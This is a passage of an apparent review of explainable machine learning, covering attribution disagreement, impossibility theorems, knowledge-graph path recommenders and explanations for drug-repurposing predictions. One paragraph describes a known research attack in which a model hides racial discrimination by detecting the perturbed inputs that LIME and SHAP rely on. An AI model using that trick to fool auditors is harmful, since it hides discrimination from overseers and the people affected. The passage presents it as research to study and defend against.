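Attributions can mislead even without medical penalties. For *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) interviewed 25 data scientists, and 21 had often seen explanation methods disagree about the same prediction. One described a loan refusal in which one method treated the applicant's bankruptcy as a reason for refusing and another treated it as a reason against. The researchers also ran six methods on four datasets, and the methods often disagreed. When they showed 24 data scientists pairs of conflicting explanations, 86% of the responses relied on an arbitrary rule, such as choosing a favourite method, or gave no way to decide.

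Sarpong and Commey argue that it usually makes no sense to ask which explanation method is right, because methods that make different assumptions about absent features answer different questions. They want researchers to report those assumptions and offer a ten-item checklist. This is a fair defence of the methods, but it does not help a loan officer who has two contradictory charts and does not know which question either one answers. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) takes a more practical approach and trains the model itself so that explanation methods agree about it more often. Users would see fewer contradictions, but the methods could still agree on a wrong explanation.

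A model's owner can also deliberately make LIME and SHAP produce misleading explanations. Both methods rely on altered copies of a case, many of which look unlike any real case. Slack and colleagues trained a detector to recognise these copies, then built a model that based its predictions for real defendants on race alone but switched to harmless features whenever the detector flagged one. Because LIME and SHAP explain a model mostly from its output on such copies, their explanations could make this racist model look unbiased.

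*SHLIME* (2025) proposes a defence against such models. More simply, an auditor can compare the model's decisions about real defendants of different races. The trick works only if the model keeps discriminating against real people, so the discrimination remains visible in the outcomes.

### What the impossibility theorems prove

Even with an honest owner and a single agreed method, there are mathematical limits to what users can learn from an attribution. In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) asked whether a user can use an attribution to infer how a model would respond if one feature changed.

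The difficulty is easiest to see in a model that bases the dose on glucose alone. Suppose it recommends 10 units for one patient, compared with an average of 7. The shares have to add up to the difference, so glucose gets +3. If the patient's glucose went up slightly, one such model might raise the dose to 11 and another might lower it to 9, but glucose would get +3 in both. The figure compares the patient with the average, but a doctor could easily read it as a forecast of how the dose would change if glucose rose.

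The main theorem extends this to many features. It applies to every method whose shares add up and which treats features separately when they do not interact, including SHAP and Integrated Gradients. If the models under consideration are flexible enough, then for any two ways a model might respond to a feature near a given case, Bilodeau and colleagues can construct one model that responds each way, with both receiving the same attribution for that feature. No rule for reading the attribution can therefore guarantee better results than guessing.

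The guarantee has to hold for every model a network could in theory represent, including very odd ones. SHAP may therefore work well on particular networks, and for linear models it recovers the behaviour exactly. To test attributions in practice, Bilodeau and colleagues trained ordinary neural networks on five tabular datasets and three image collections. They used attributions to predict whether raising a feature would increase the output, and whether the output was sensitive to the feature. SHAP and Integrated Gradients came close to random guessing in almost every experiment. LIME and other methods that use only the model's behaviour near the case sometimes did much better on tabular data, but not reliably.

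These results matter more to a doctor who wants to know what the network would recommend if glucose rose than to one who only wants to know which facts set this patient apart from the average.

Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025) worked out what a user must know for an explanation to help in *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* They call an explanation informative if it rules out some behaviour on other cases that the prediction alone left open. SHAP values rule out nothing if the model may be a decision tree of any depth, because such a tree can have a tiny branch for almost any case and behave differently everywhere else. Explaining many cases does not solve the problem either.

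If the user knows that the tree is shallow, SHAP values for one patient do restrict what it can output for others, because a tree with three levels of questions can give at most eight different outputs. Günther and colleagues still see uses for attributions for complex models, such as exploring data or looking for bugs, where a false lead does little harm. For high-stakes decisions, they recommend adding information about how complex or stable the model is, which a list of ten influential items does not contain.

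Correlated features cause a separate problem. A patient's insulin doses on two successive days are usually similar, so one network might rely on the first day's dose and an equally accurate network on the second. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves that when features are strongly correlated, no ranking of them can be faithful, stable and complete at the same time. SHAP's top-ranked feature was unstable in 68% of 77 public datasets. SHAP calculates the Shapley values correctly for each model, so the problem is drawing conclusions from a single trained model.

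*Sum-of-Parts* (2023) shows that correlated features can make attributions fail even for very simple functions. It also proves that attributions to groups of features can succeed where attributions to single features fail. In the insulin example, the explanation might then list "recent doses" as one item instead of several correlated ones.

Bilodeau and colleagues recommend deciding exactly what one wants to know and then running the model on changed inputs. Suppose the output never changes faster than the input, and the user wants to know whether changing a feature by up to 5% can move the output by at least 1%. By their formula, five random changes to a single feature would have about a 92% chance of detecting such an effect. The number of runs needed rises steeply when features have to change together, reaching roughly 20,000 for ten features.

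Many clinical questions involve only one or two features. A doctor who doubts how the Zhongshan network handles rising glucose could enter a few higher readings and see whether the recommended dose goes up. This would test the network itself, so no penalty on the explanation could change the result.

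## Film and music recommendations explained by knowledge-graph paths

Specialists at Zhongshan could correct the explanations of insulin doses without changing the doses. In path-based recommenders, the recommendation and its explanation are more closely linked, because both come from the same search of a knowledge graph. Four systems built since 2019 use this approach in different ways: PGPR trains a program to walk through the graph, LOGER adds logical rules, PLM has a language model write the path, and PEARLM stops the language model from inventing links.

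### Walking from a viewer to a film

*Knowledge is Power, Understanding is Impact* (Balloccu, Boratto and colleagues, 2023) describes how PGPR trains an agent, a program that moves through the graph one link at a time. The agent starts at a user and earns a high reward if it ends at an item that suits that user. Over many attempts, it learns which links tend to lead to rewards. Once trained, it follows links that are likely to lead to suitable items instead of listing every possible path.

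If Ana has watched *Mother's Day*, an agent searching the knowledge graph might reach *Almost Famous* through Kate Hudson, who acted in both films, or through another viewer who watched both. The system has room to show only one of these paths as the reason for its recommendation. *Reinforcement Recommendation Reasoning through Knowledge Graphs for Explanation Path Quality* (Balloccu, Boratto and colleagues, 2022) describes how recommenders of this kind choose. The model ranks films by their estimated relevance to the user. It separately estimates how likely the agent is to follow each path, and uses that estimate to pick the path to display. If the path through the other viewer has a probability of 5% and the path through Kate Hudson 2%, Ana reads that somebody who watched *Mother's Day* also liked *Almost Famous*.

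The displayed path was part of the search, but it is only one of several paths to the film, and the film's rank came from a separate score. Designers can also change which path the user sees. Balloccu and colleagues propose favouring paths that cite recently watched films, well-known actors or a wider variety of links, because recommenders otherwise tend to give "another viewer liked it" as the reason, which users may find vague. Under a rule that favours variety, Ana might instead see an equally true explanation for the same film that mentions Kate Hudson.

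Showing paths may somewhat reduce the quality of the recommendations. In a 2023 comparison, Balloccu and colleagues found seven path-based recommenders in the literature but could get only three to run. They tested these on about a million records each of film and music choices. They measured ranking quality with normalised discounted cumulative gain (NDCG), which compares a list with the best possible ordering. If only one film on the list suits the user, the list scores 1 when that film comes first and 0.5 when it comes third. PGPR, one of the path-based recommenders, scored 0.28 for films and 0.31 for music. The best of three graph-based recommenders that give no explanations scored 0.29 for films and 0.40 for music. With so few systems, the difference between the two groups was not statistically significant.

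PGPR's disadvantage was clearer in the range of items it recommended. It recommended 42% of the films in the catalogue to at least one person, while the broadest of the other recommenders reached 75%. For music the figures were 20% and 91%, possibly because many of the songs can be reached by only a few paths. Some recommendations also lacked a path. In lists of ten, PGPR had a path for every film and 98% of the songs, but in lists of 100 it had one for 78% of the films and only 15% of the songs.

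A path can also be true but explain very little. In *The Utility of LLMs in Recommender Systems Explanation Evaluation*, Wardatzky, Rossetto and colleagues (2026) ran PGPR on another collection of film ratings. One path it produced goes from a viewer to *Interstellar*, then to the genre "drama film", then to *Dark Water*. The viewer can check each link, but so many films are dramas that the path gives almost no reason for choosing *Dark Water*.

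### Adding logical rules

In *Faithfully Explainable Recommendation via Neural Logic Reasoning*, Zhu, Xian and colleagues (2021) objected that PGPR takes too little account of each user's past behaviour. Their system, LOGER, which they tested on Amazon products instead of films, guides the search with logical rules. One rule might be that a customer who buys a product will buy another of the same brand. Software mines the rules from the graph, and training weights each one by how well it predicts purchases across all customers.

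LOGER then scores every rule for each customer:

score = weight × (the customer's past matches for this rule ÷ the customer's past matches for all rules)

Suppose a shopper's history contains ten matches, six for the brand rule and four for a rule about product features. If the brand rule has a weight of 0.5 and the feature rule a weight of 1, their scores are 0.5 × 6/10 = 0.3 and 1 × 4/10 = 0.4. The feature rule scores higher, although the brand rule fits more of the shopper's purchases. A neural network then builds paths for the shopper and can use only the highest-scoring rules.

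The rules also influence which products the shopper sees. LOGER ranks a product by adding two estimates of how likely the shopper is to buy it, one from the rules and one from embeddings. An explanation based on the rules therefore covers only part of the ranking. The combination worked well. For mobile phones and accessories, LOGER's ranking quality was 0.32, compared with 0.24 for PGPR.

Zhu and colleagues describe LOGER's explanations as faithful, but they measured consistency with the customer's past behaviour. For 50 customers, they counted how often each rule appeared in about 1,000 paths that led to earlier purchases and in 20 explanation paths per customer. They then calculated how far the two distributions differed, with 0 meaning identical. For phones, LOGER scored 0.47 and PGPR 0.56. Twenty people who compared example paths also ranked LOGER's as the most consistent with past behaviour.

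Such consistency doesn't show what produced the recommendation, though it may make an explanation feel personal. A program that ignored the rules when choosing products could still score well by printing paths in the right proportions. If LOGER recommended something for an unusual reason, an accurate account of that reason would lower its score.

### A language model that writes paths

A language model predicts the next word from the words before it. PLM, published in 2022, applies this to knowledge-graph paths. It treats every user, film, actor and relation as a word, so that "Ana, watched, *Mother's Day*, stars, Kate Hudson, starred in, *Almost Famous*" is a sentence. The model trains on many such sentences, then completes new ones that begin with "Ana, watched" and recommends the film at the end of each.

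This procedure does not restrict the model to existing links, so after *Mother's Day* and "stars", it can name an actor who was never in the film. *Path-based summary explanations for graph recommenders* (Pla Karidi and Pitoura, 2024) describes PLM as a system that generates new paths beyond those in the graph. This is useful because knowledge graphs are incomplete and a recommender that needs a stored path will miss some good items, but an explanation that cites an invented link is no longer grounded in the graph.

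Balloccu and colleagues defined the path faithfulness rate in their article on PEARLM to measure how often this happens. It is the share of generated paths of a given length in which every link is well formed and present in the graph. If a model generates 50 three-step paths and only three consist entirely of stored links, the rate is 0.06.

That was PLM's rate for films at three steps, and its rate for music was 0.10. After one step the rates were 0.58 for films and 0.65 for music, and after two steps they were 0.35 and 0.24. The first step is supposed to name something the user has watched or listened to, so about four in ten film explanations were already wrong at that point. These figures come from a reconstruction of PLM, because its original code was not available, and the original may have done better or worse.

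### Blocking links that are not in the graph

PEARLM also trains a language model on paths, which it collects by random walks through the graph. Each walk starts with a user and an item they chose, and ends at another item they chose. PEARLM's main addition is that when the trained model generates a new path, the software blocks any continuation the graph doesn't allow before each step.

Suppose the path so far is "Ana, watched, *Mother's Day*, stars", and the model gives three actors these probabilities:

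| | Before blocking | After blocking |
|---|---|---|
| An actor who is not in the cast | 0.5 | 0 |
| Kate Hudson | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| Julia Roberts | 0.2 | 0.4 |

The software sets the first actor's score to minus infinity, which makes that actor's probability zero. The other two probabilities add up to 0.5, so dividing each by 0.5 gives 0.6 and 0.4. Kate Hudson is now the most likely next step, instead of one that would have been false.

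PEARLM generates 100 paths for each user in this way, ranks them by the average probability of their steps, and recommends the items at the end of the highest-ranked paths. The block therefore affects the recommendations as well as the explanations, unlike the medical penalties at Zhongshan.

Balloccu and colleagues tested both language-model systems with and without blocking:

| | Films: ranking quality | Films: path faithfulness rate | Music: ranking quality | Music: path faithfulness rate |
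|---|---|---|---|---|
| PLM | 0.27 | 0.06 | 0.28 | 0.10 |
| PLM with blocking | 0.27 | 1.0 | 0.28 | 1.0 |
| PEARLM without blocking | 0.45 | 0.11 | 0.60 | 0.14 |
| PEARLM | 0.44 | 1.0 | 0.59 | 1.0 |

Blocking guarantees a rate of 1.0, so that column mostly confirms that the software works. The useful result is that ranking quality barely fell, so designers can have grounded paths with almost no loss, although the system may struggle to fill a long list for a user with few links in the graph. The method depends on a fixed list of permitted next steps, which a language model that writes free text from retrieved graph facts doesn't have.

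Most of PEARLM's lead over PLM comes from how the two systems learn their embeddings, not from blocking. PLM starts with embeddings trained for another task, while PEARLM learns its own from the paths. When PLM also learned its embeddings from the paths, its score for films rose from 0.27 to 0.40. The size of PEARLM's lead over older recommenders is less certain. PGPR scored 0.31 for music in the 2023 comparison but 0.18 in the article on PEARLM, although largely the same researchers ran both tests on what they describe as the same data.

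### What a valid path leaves open

The path faithfulness rate is misleadingly named, because it measures whether paths are grounded in one particular graph, not whether they are faithful. That graph may lack some true links, since nobody has recorded every fact about every film. It may also contain false links, and a recommender that cites them will still score 1.0.

A valid path also doesn't show that its facts caused the recommendation. The path and the recommendation are more closely connected in PEARLM than in PGPR, because PEARLM ranks the paths themselves and has no separate relevance score for films. But a path through Kate Hudson might still rank first mainly because its last step leads to a film that nearly everyone likes. Blocking can also raise the probability of an unlikely step. If the graph lists only one cast member for a film, that actor's probability becomes 1, however low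 it was before.

One could test this directly by deleting the link between Kate Hudson and *Mother's Day*, running the recommender again and checking whether *Almost Famous* falls down the list. If it keeps its place because dozens of other paths lead to it, the recommendation did not depend on the Kate Hudson link. Balloccu and colleagues did not run this test, but their table shows that PLM ranked films equally well when 6% of its paths were valid and when all of them were. This suggests that the quality of its recommendations depended little on whether the links it cited were true.

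*KG4RecEval* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested the value of the facts more directly by damaging the knowledge graphs that ten recommenders use as input, in several ways and across four datasets on films, books and music. One test removed every outside fact and left only the records of who had chosen what. Another replaced a growing share of the facts with random ones, so that the graph might list "historical film" as the director of *Dunkirk*.

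Accuracy here is the reciprocal of the position of the first suitable item in each user's list, averaged across users, so first place counts as 1 and second place as 0.5. Without the knowledge graph's facts, using only records of users' choices, eight of the ten recommenders became more accurate on one of the two book collections. For music, CFKG's accuracy rose from 0.558 to 0.790. But removing the facts made some systems less accurate, such as KGRec, which fell from 0.672 to 0.533 for films.

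Random false facts in the knowledge graph reduced accuracy surprisingly little. Only one recommender, KGIN, became steadily less accurate on all four collections as the share of false facts grew. The others kept between 87% and 102% of their original accuracy. Among these, KTUP's accuracy fell by an average of 0.3% when every fact in the graph was false.

This weakens a common argument for path explanations, that a recommender which uses a knowledge graph and performs well must be drawing on the graph's facts. For several of these systems, an explanation citing a film's director would have cited a fact the system didn't need to perform well. The concern is greatest when a separate program adds the path after the recommendation has been made.

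All ten recommenders blend the graph into embeddings or pass information along its links, and none builds its recommendations from explicit paths. The results therefore do not show that PGPR or PEARLM ignores the facts in its paths. Without actors in the graph, for example, PEARLM could no longer reach a film through an actor. Average accuracy also does not reveal changes for individual users, because a false fact can improve one person's list and worsen another's. A path can also be useful even if the recommender didn't need it, since a viewer who likes Kate Hudson learns from it that she is in the film.

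The experiment with random facts shows how little the path faithfulness rate guarantees. If PEARLM ran on the fully scrambled graph, blocking would still keep its rate at 1.0. Ana might then read that a film shares a director, "historical film", with *Dunkirk*, and this would count as a perfect explanation.

### Can people spot a false path?

Ana would notice that error at once, but most false links are less obvious. Before building PEARLM, Balloccu and colleagues surveyed 164 people to find out how well people detect them. Each participant received an invented viewing history and judged explanations for recommended films. The baseline explanation cited a film the person had "watched", and another type cited a similar user. Path explanations linked the two films through something like a common actor, and some of these links were false. The researchers warned one randomly chosen group beforehand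 that explanations might contain errors and gave the other group no warning.

Only 23.3% of participants detected the false paths. The warning made matters worse:

| | No warning | Warning |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged a false path | 33.3% | 13.3% |
| Flagged an accurate path | 10.7% | 22.0% |

People who had received no warning were three times as likely to flag a false path as an accurate one, but people who had been warned flagged accurate paths more often than false ones. The warned group had become more suspicious but worse at telling false paths from accurate ones, which is close to the opposite of calibrated trust.

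The ratings showed a similar pattern. Participants scored each explanation from 1 to 3 on seven qualities, including transparency, trust and satisfaction. Across all seven, participants who received no warning gave accurate paths an average of 2.01 and false paths 1.57, a difference of 0.44. Those who were warned gave them 1.82 and 1.72, a difference of only 0.10.

Participants without a warning rated false paths as more transparent than the plain baseline (2.00 against 1.66) but trusted them less (1.51 against 1.67). Naming an actor or a director apparently makes a system look open even when the connection is wrong, but something about the explanation still lowers people's trust. In the article's table, false paths received the lowest trust scores in both groups, which contradicts the statement in its text that path explanations earned more trust than the alternatives whether or not they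 were accurate.

The article reports no significance tests, so chance may explain some of the differences, including part of the effect of the warning. The accurate paths were written by hand, while PLM generated the false ones, so clumsy phrasing could have lowered the false paths' ratings or revealed that they were false. The invented histories also make the task artificial. Ana knows whether she has watched *Mother's Day*, but a participant has to remember what an assigned profile contained. Real users might therefore catch more errors in the first link of a path, though they would have no advantage in checking the cast of a film they have never seen.

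People can in principle check a grounded explanation, but this helps only if somebody does. A general warning gives people a reason to doubt every explanation without helping them tell which ones they should doubt. A link from the actor's name to the cast list might help more, since a doubtful viewer could check the explanation in a few seconds.

### True explanations and popular ones

Blocking removes false links but can't make people prefer true explanations. Wardatzky and colleagues tested whether people prefer them, using film recommendations from PGPR and explanations written by a language model. In one version, the model received the actual path. In others, it received the user's viewing history, or no information about either the user or the recommender. With no information, it made up a viewing history or a favourite genre. The 216 participants who passed the attention checks each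 rated one version.

Human judges gave the lowest ratings to explanations based on the true path, which averaged 3.12 out of 5 across six qualities. They gave the highest ratings, averaging 3.63, to explanations written without any facts about the user or the recommender. Fourteen language models that rated the same kinds of explanation also ranked those based on the true path last, so replacing the human judges with them would not have corrected the preference.

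Length may account for some of this. The path explanations were single sentences of about 28 words, much shorter than the others, and participants tended to rate longer texts higher. Participants were also judging recommendations for somebody else. A person who has never watched a western would probably notice the mistake if an explanation cited their love of westerns. Wardatzky and colleagues make the same point, but still advise designers to check the facts in an explanation rather than rely on readers to do so.

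Participants gave scrutability the highest average rating of the six qualities. Scrutability here meant agreeing that the explanation would help them identify wrong recommendations. Four of the five versions of the explanation contained nothing about the path that had led to the film, so people evidently felt able to catch the recommender's mistakes even without being told how it worked.

In *From latent factors to language*, Manderlier, Lecron and colleagues (2025) found a milder form of the same problem with a recommender that has no knowledge graph and is designed to be readable. The recommender describes each person as a mixture of five typical viewers. If Ana is 60% a viewer who would give a film 5 stars and 40% one who would give it 3, her predicted rating is 0.6 × 5 + 0.4 × 3 = 4.2. That calculation is easy to follow, so a faithful explanation was available.

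In the study, 326 students and staff at a Belgian university each rated three personal recommendations. One group saw no explanation. For the other three groups, a language model wrote explanations from the typical viewers and their weights, from films the person had liked, or from both. Participants found the explanations based on liked films more transparent than those based on the recommender's actual workings, and agreed more strongly that they helped them understand how the system worked. However, the recommender does not compare new films directly with old favourites. The differences in ratings were small, and trust did not differ significantly.

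These results are only weak evidence that people dislike faithful explanations, because the language model in the model-based version was instructed not to mention the weights or the method and to write engaging advice instead. One of the resulting texts recommended *Forrest Gump* for its epic, emotional story and deep characters. Several participants complained that such texts could apply to any film or any user. The language model had received faithful information but left most of it out. A sentence saying that Ana resembles viewers who gave the film 5 stars would have been a fairer test.

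The history-based explanations also had faults. One likened *Iron Man* to *Gone Girl*, and participants complained of weak comparisons and of seeing the same few films repeatedly. Participants were less satisfied with explanations that combined the two sources than with those that used either source alone, and some could not see how the films mentioned in the combined version were connected.

It is harder to tell whether any of these explanations led to better choices. As Manderlier and colleagues recount, Nava Tintarev and Judith Masthoff distinguished seven aims for explanations in 2007 and pointed out that they can conflict. These aims include satisfaction and effectiveness, meaning how well an explanation helps people judge whether they will like an item. Manderlier and colleagues asked participants whether the explanation helped them decide if they would like the film, which measures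 how well informed people felt. To measure the quality of the decision, researchers would have to ask for one rating after the explanation and another after the film, then compare the two. An explanation that persuaded viewers to expect a good film would then score poorly if they disliked the film, even if they had enjoyed reading the explanation.

The study included one check on persuasion. Participants rated the recommended films about equally whether or not they had seen an explanation, so there was no sign that explanations inflated their opinions. They tended to agree that the explanations made them more likely to watch the films, but nobody recorded whether they did.

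### Shorter explanations for a whole list

A user who receives ten recommendations may not want to read ten paths. Pla Karidi and Pitoura therefore combine them into one small network that connects the user to all the recommended items. Their method looks for a Steiner tree, the set of links with the lowest total weight that joins a given set of points, and a setting determines how strongly it favours links from the original paths. In one example, three paths to films by Theo Angelopoulos contain 13 links in total, and the combined network has six.

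The shorter version is easier to read, but it no longer records how the recommender found the films. The summary keeps the user, *Ulysses' Gaze*, the director, the genre "drama" and the three recommended films. Connecting these seven points takes six links, but only five of the original links run between them, so the summary must include at least one link that was in none of the original paths. That link may well be true, since the summary draws on the same graph, but the recommender didn't use it to reach any of the three films.

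To find out whether people liked the summaries, Pla Karidi and Pitoura showed 30 students who worked on machine-learning projects five pairs of explanations each and asked which was more useful for making a decision. The students chose the summary in 118 of 150 cases (78.67%). But the explanations used codes instead of names. In a typical line, user 94 had watched item 612, which was related to external entity 81 and so to item 2405. Nobody could tell whether these links were sensible or decide whether to watch item 2405, so the students' preference probably shows that people would rather read a short string of codes than a long one.

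Pla Karidi and Pitoura also measured how much control an explanation gives the user, which they call actionability. They calculated it as the proportion of points in the explanation that are items, such as films, because a user can change the rating of a film but not the name of its director. They did not test whether changing a rating changed the next list of recommendations.

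## Drug candidates explained by a medical knowledge graph

Path explanations are more promising in drug research than in film recommendation, because drug researchers already explain a drug's effects through chains of biological links and have reason to check each link. Viewers rarely check why a streaming service recommended a film, and little depends on the recommendation. Many drug researchers work on drug repurposing, or finding new uses for existing drugs.

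*A foundation model for clinician-centered drug repurposing* (Huang, Chandak and colleagues, 2024) describes TxGNN, a model that ranks 7,957 approved and experimental drugs as possible treatments for 17,080 diseases. About 92% of these diseases have no approved drug. TxGNN ranks drugs for each disease rather than each patient, so the list is the same for everyone with that disease. Huang and colleagues hope to add patient data later. For now, the intended users are experts who must decide which few candidates deserve laboratory tests and clinical trials.

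### How TxGNN scores a drug

TxGNN's knowledge graph links 123,527 entities, including drugs, diseases, genes and symptoms, through about 8.1 million edges (links between two entities). A graph neural network calculates an embedding for each entity from the entities around it. Every embedding starts as random numbers, and the network then repeats three steps:

1. It turns each entity's numbers into messages for its neighbours, using different weights for each type of relation.
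2. For each entity, it averages the incoming messages of each type.
3. It adds these averages to the entity's own numbers.

After one round, a drug's embedding contains information about the proteins it acts on. After two, it also contains information about the diseases linked to those proteins. Training adjusts the weights in two stages. The network first learns to predict every type of link in the graph, then focuses on links between drugs and diseases.

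TxGNN scores a drug-disease pair by multiplying the two embeddings and a set of weights for the relation "treats" number by number, then adding up the results. If the disease's embedding is (1, 2), the drug's is (2, 1) and the weights are (0.5, 1), the sum is 1 × 0.5 × 2 + 2 × 1 × 1 = 3, which a standard formula converts to a score of 0.95 out of 1.

Rare diseases have few links, so their embeddings contain little information. TxGNN therefore mixes in the embeddings of similar diseases, which share genes, symptoms or other neighbours. Under Huang and colleagues' formula, a disease with no links of the relevant type takes 90% of its final embedding from similar diseases, and one with five takes 22%. When the researchers hid all known drugs for the test diseases, TxGNN identified treatments 19% better than the next best method. However, the borrowed information comes from a similarity calculation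 instead of an edge, so a path from the drug to the disease may not show it.

### Finding the edges that matter

TxGNN blends the graph into embeddings, so Huang and colleagues have to work out afterwards which edges influenced a prediction. They use GraphMask, a method from Schlichtkrull, De Cao and Titov's *Interpreting Graph Neural Networks for NLP With Differentiable Edge Masking* (2020). GraphMask is a post-hoc method, although Huang and colleagues call it self-explaining. A second, smaller network learns to explain TxGNN after TxGNN has finished training.

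For every edge in every round, GraphMask sets a gate to 1 or 0:

message used = gate × original message + (1 − gate) × stand-in message

An open gate (1) lets the original message through, while a closed gate (0) replaces it with a stand-in shared by all edges of that type in that round. The stand-in is needed because a network trained on entities with many neighbours can become unstable when most of their messages disappear.

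GraphMask is trained to close as many gates as possible while keeping TxGNN's scores close to the originals. All gates start open, and a gate closes if the original message turns out to be unnecessary. The edges whose gates stay open form the explanation, and each has an importance score between 0 and 1.

A more obvious approach, searching for the smallest set of edges that gives the same answer for each prediction, can mislead, as Schlichtkrull and colleagues showed with a toy model. The model predicts whether a graph has more black edges than blue ones. When it does, the search keeps a single black edge, because one black edge is still more than no blue ones. The model had used all the black and blue edges, and the search found only 16.7% of them.

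GraphMask found all of them, and 98.8% of the edges it selected were correct. It learns one rule from many examples and evaluates each edge without access to the answer, so it can't work backwards to a shortcut. This is a rare test of faithfulness because the researchers knew the right explanation, but the toy model is far simpler than TxGNN.

### A sleeping pill for Kleefstra syndrome

Kleefstra syndrome is a rare genetic disease that delays speech and often involves autism and weak muscles. TxGNN's top candidate for treating it is zolpidem, a sleeping pill, with a score of 0.917. One of the paths in the explanation has four links:

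- Kleefstra syndrome is associated with the gene *EHMT1*.
- *EHMT1* is active in the prefrontal cortex, a region at the front of the brain.
- *GABRA1*, a gene for part of a receptor that quietens brain cells, is also active there.
- Zolpidem acts on that receptor.

An expert can look up each link, but the two in the middle are weak evidence. Many genes are active in the prefrontal cortex, and a drug that acts on one gene's product will not necessarily make up for a fault in another gene just because both are active there. In an earlier study of this type of explanation, an expert described paths from a protein to a body part to another protein as "more like a correlation rather than a causation".

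The path also doesn't show whether zolpidem would help or harm. The same four links would fit a warning against it, since a sedative seems a poor choice for an underactive brain. Huang and colleagues interpret the path favourably, citing anecdotes and some clinical studies in which zolpidem paradoxically made some people with severe brain injuries or developmental disorders more alert. This evidence comes from outside the path. It makes the idea worth investigating but doesn't establish that zolpidem helps people with Kleefstra syndrome.

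Even checking the path takes some care, because the article's diagram names *GABRA1*, while its text names *GABRG2*, the gene for another part of the same receptor.

### Testing the explanation by deleting edges

Huang and colleagues tested whether TxGNN depends on the edges that GraphMask rates as important (those scoring above 0.5) by running it with only those edges, and then with only the others. They measured accuracy by the area under the precision-recall curve, which is higher when a model ranks real treatments above false ones and reaches 1 for a perfect ranking.

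| Edges available to TxGNN | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| All | 0.890 |
| Important edges only (14.9%) | 0.886 |
| Remaining edges only (85.1%) | 0.628 |

This is good evidence that GraphMask separates the edges TxGNN's predictions depend on from the rest. Film recommenders that performed as well with random facts would have failed a test like this. In insertion and deletion tests, the researchers also added and removed the highest-ranked edges in steps and found that those edges had a large effect on accuracy.

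However, these results are for the important edges as a group. That group is 14.9% of the graph's 8.1 million edges, or about 1.2 million, while an expert looks at a few paths of perhaps four edges each. TxGNN's predictions could depend on most of those 1.2 million edges, and zolpidem's score could still be the same without the link between *EHMT1* and the prefrontal cortex.

Perdomo-Quinteiro, Guney and Belmonte-Hernández (2026), in *Generating explainable hypotheses for drug repurposing with graph neural networks*, used a method called XAIPath to explain a different drug-ranking model. XAIPath runs the model on each path between a drug and a disease in isolation and displays the highest-scoring one. To test whether the displayed paths mattered, they deleted the top path (about three edges) for each of 3,480 drug-disease pairs and ran the model again. Its ability to distinguish real treatments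 from false ones fell from 0.991 to 0.945, where 0.5 is equivalent to guessing.

That is a noticeable drop for so few edges, but the effect varied widely. Among the top ten drugs for malaria, deleting the path lowered one drug's score by 14.12% and another's by only 0.05%. The second drug's score evidently hardly depended on the displayed path. The article also reports no comparison with deleting three random edges near the same drug, which would show how much of the drop came from removing edges in general rather than that path in particular.

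The choice of path can also be unstable. When Perdomo-Quinteiro and colleagues replaced a tenth of the graph's edges, the top path stayed the same for 62.8% of 100 drug-disease pairs. In another test, the top path matched a mechanism recorded by human curators for 52% of 82 pairs.

The model proposed capecitabine, a cancer drug, for the muscle-wasting disease DMD, but its top path made no biological sense. Perdomo-Quinteiro and colleagues suggest that researchers can discard such candidates, so even an implausible path can be useful. A method that favoured medically sensible explanations, like the one at Zhongshan, might have hidden that path.

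### Twelve experts and sixteen predictions

Huang and colleagues report that explanations raised experts' accuracy by 46% and their confidence by 49%. *Extending the Nested Model for User-Centric XAI* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2022) describes the pilot study behind both figures in more detail. The participants were five practising doctors, five clinical researchers and two medical students who had worked as pharmacists. Each judged whether 16 predicted drugs could treat the diseases they were predicted for. Twelve of the predictions were right.

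Each of the 12 experts saw four predictions with only the model's confidence score and four with each of three types of explanation, so each version received 48 judgements. One type listed important neighbours of the drug and the disease, another showed a small network around them, and the third showed paths between them. The researchers varied the order and used GraphMask for all three types, so only the presentation differed.

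| | Score only | Neighbours | Network | Paths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct judgements (of 48) | 26 | 26 | 32 | 38 |
| Confidence (1 to 5) | 2.4 | 2.7 | 3.2 | 3.5 |
| Seconds per prediction | 18 | 93 | 92 | 58 |

Correct judgements rose from 26 (54%) to 38 (79%), a relative increase of 46%. The improvement is large but only just statistically significant (p = 0.044). The experts took three times as long with paths as with the score alone, which suggests that they read the paths. Not all explanations helped, since lists of neighbours took even longer to read and left accuracy unchanged.

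These results do not show whether the experts' trust was calibrated. Someone who agreed with all 16 predictions would have been right 75% of the time, only slightly less often than the experts with paths. If the researchers spread the wrong predictions evenly, the 48 judgements made with paths covered 36 right predictions and 12 wrong ones. Two very different groups of experts could then have produced the same result:

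| | Experts who agree with almost everything | Experts who catch most errors |
|---|---|---|
| Right predictions accepted (of 36) | 36 | 28 |
| Wrong predictions rejected (of 12) | 2 | 10 |
| Correct judgements (of 48) | 38 | 38 |

Neither article says which pattern is closer to the truth. Huang and colleagues report separately only that explanations made experts more confident when the prediction was right. They give no matching figure for wrong predictions, although they conclude that paths helped experts "identify failure points".

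Even with those figures, four wrong predictions would be too few to estimate how often experts catch errors. Each expert saw about one of them with a path. If the experts had caught the error in 6 of the 12 judgements, the true detection rate could plausibly be between about 21% and 79%. The uncertainty is even greater because the 12 judgements cover only four drug-disease pairs, so a single obvious mistake could raise the rate considerably. A better study would include many more wrong predictions, some of them with plausible paths.

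The paths may still have been useful if they mainly persuaded experts to accept more predictions. With only a score, experts made 22 mistakes. They accepted at most 12 wrong predictions, so they must have rejected at least 10 correct ones. In drug research, such underreliance can mean abandoning a treatment that works.

Accepting a wrong drug candidate usually wastes laboratory time, and later trials should reveal the error. But one pain specialist told Wang and colleagues that after checking a drug's mechanism and possible side effects, he would prescribe it to some patients whom standard treatments had not helped. He would run a trial only if the drug seemed to work. A convincing path to a wrong drug in the knowledge graph could therefore lead him to prescribe that drug before any trial.

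### What experts prefer

In the questionnaire after the study, 11 of the 12 experts agreed that TxGNN's predictions and explanations were valuable. In the interviews, Wang and colleagues saw no sign of blind trust. All participants said they consulted their own knowledge first, and nine still read the explanations when they already knew enough to decide.

People's preferences can change once they have to use an explanation. During the tutorial, one participant thought the network display was "so much better than others". After judging the 16 predictions, the same person preferred paths and described the network as merely more attractive. Two others also changed their opinions of the explanations. If the designers had surveyed participants only about the tutorial, they might have chosen a display that took longer to read and had no clear advantage in accuracy.

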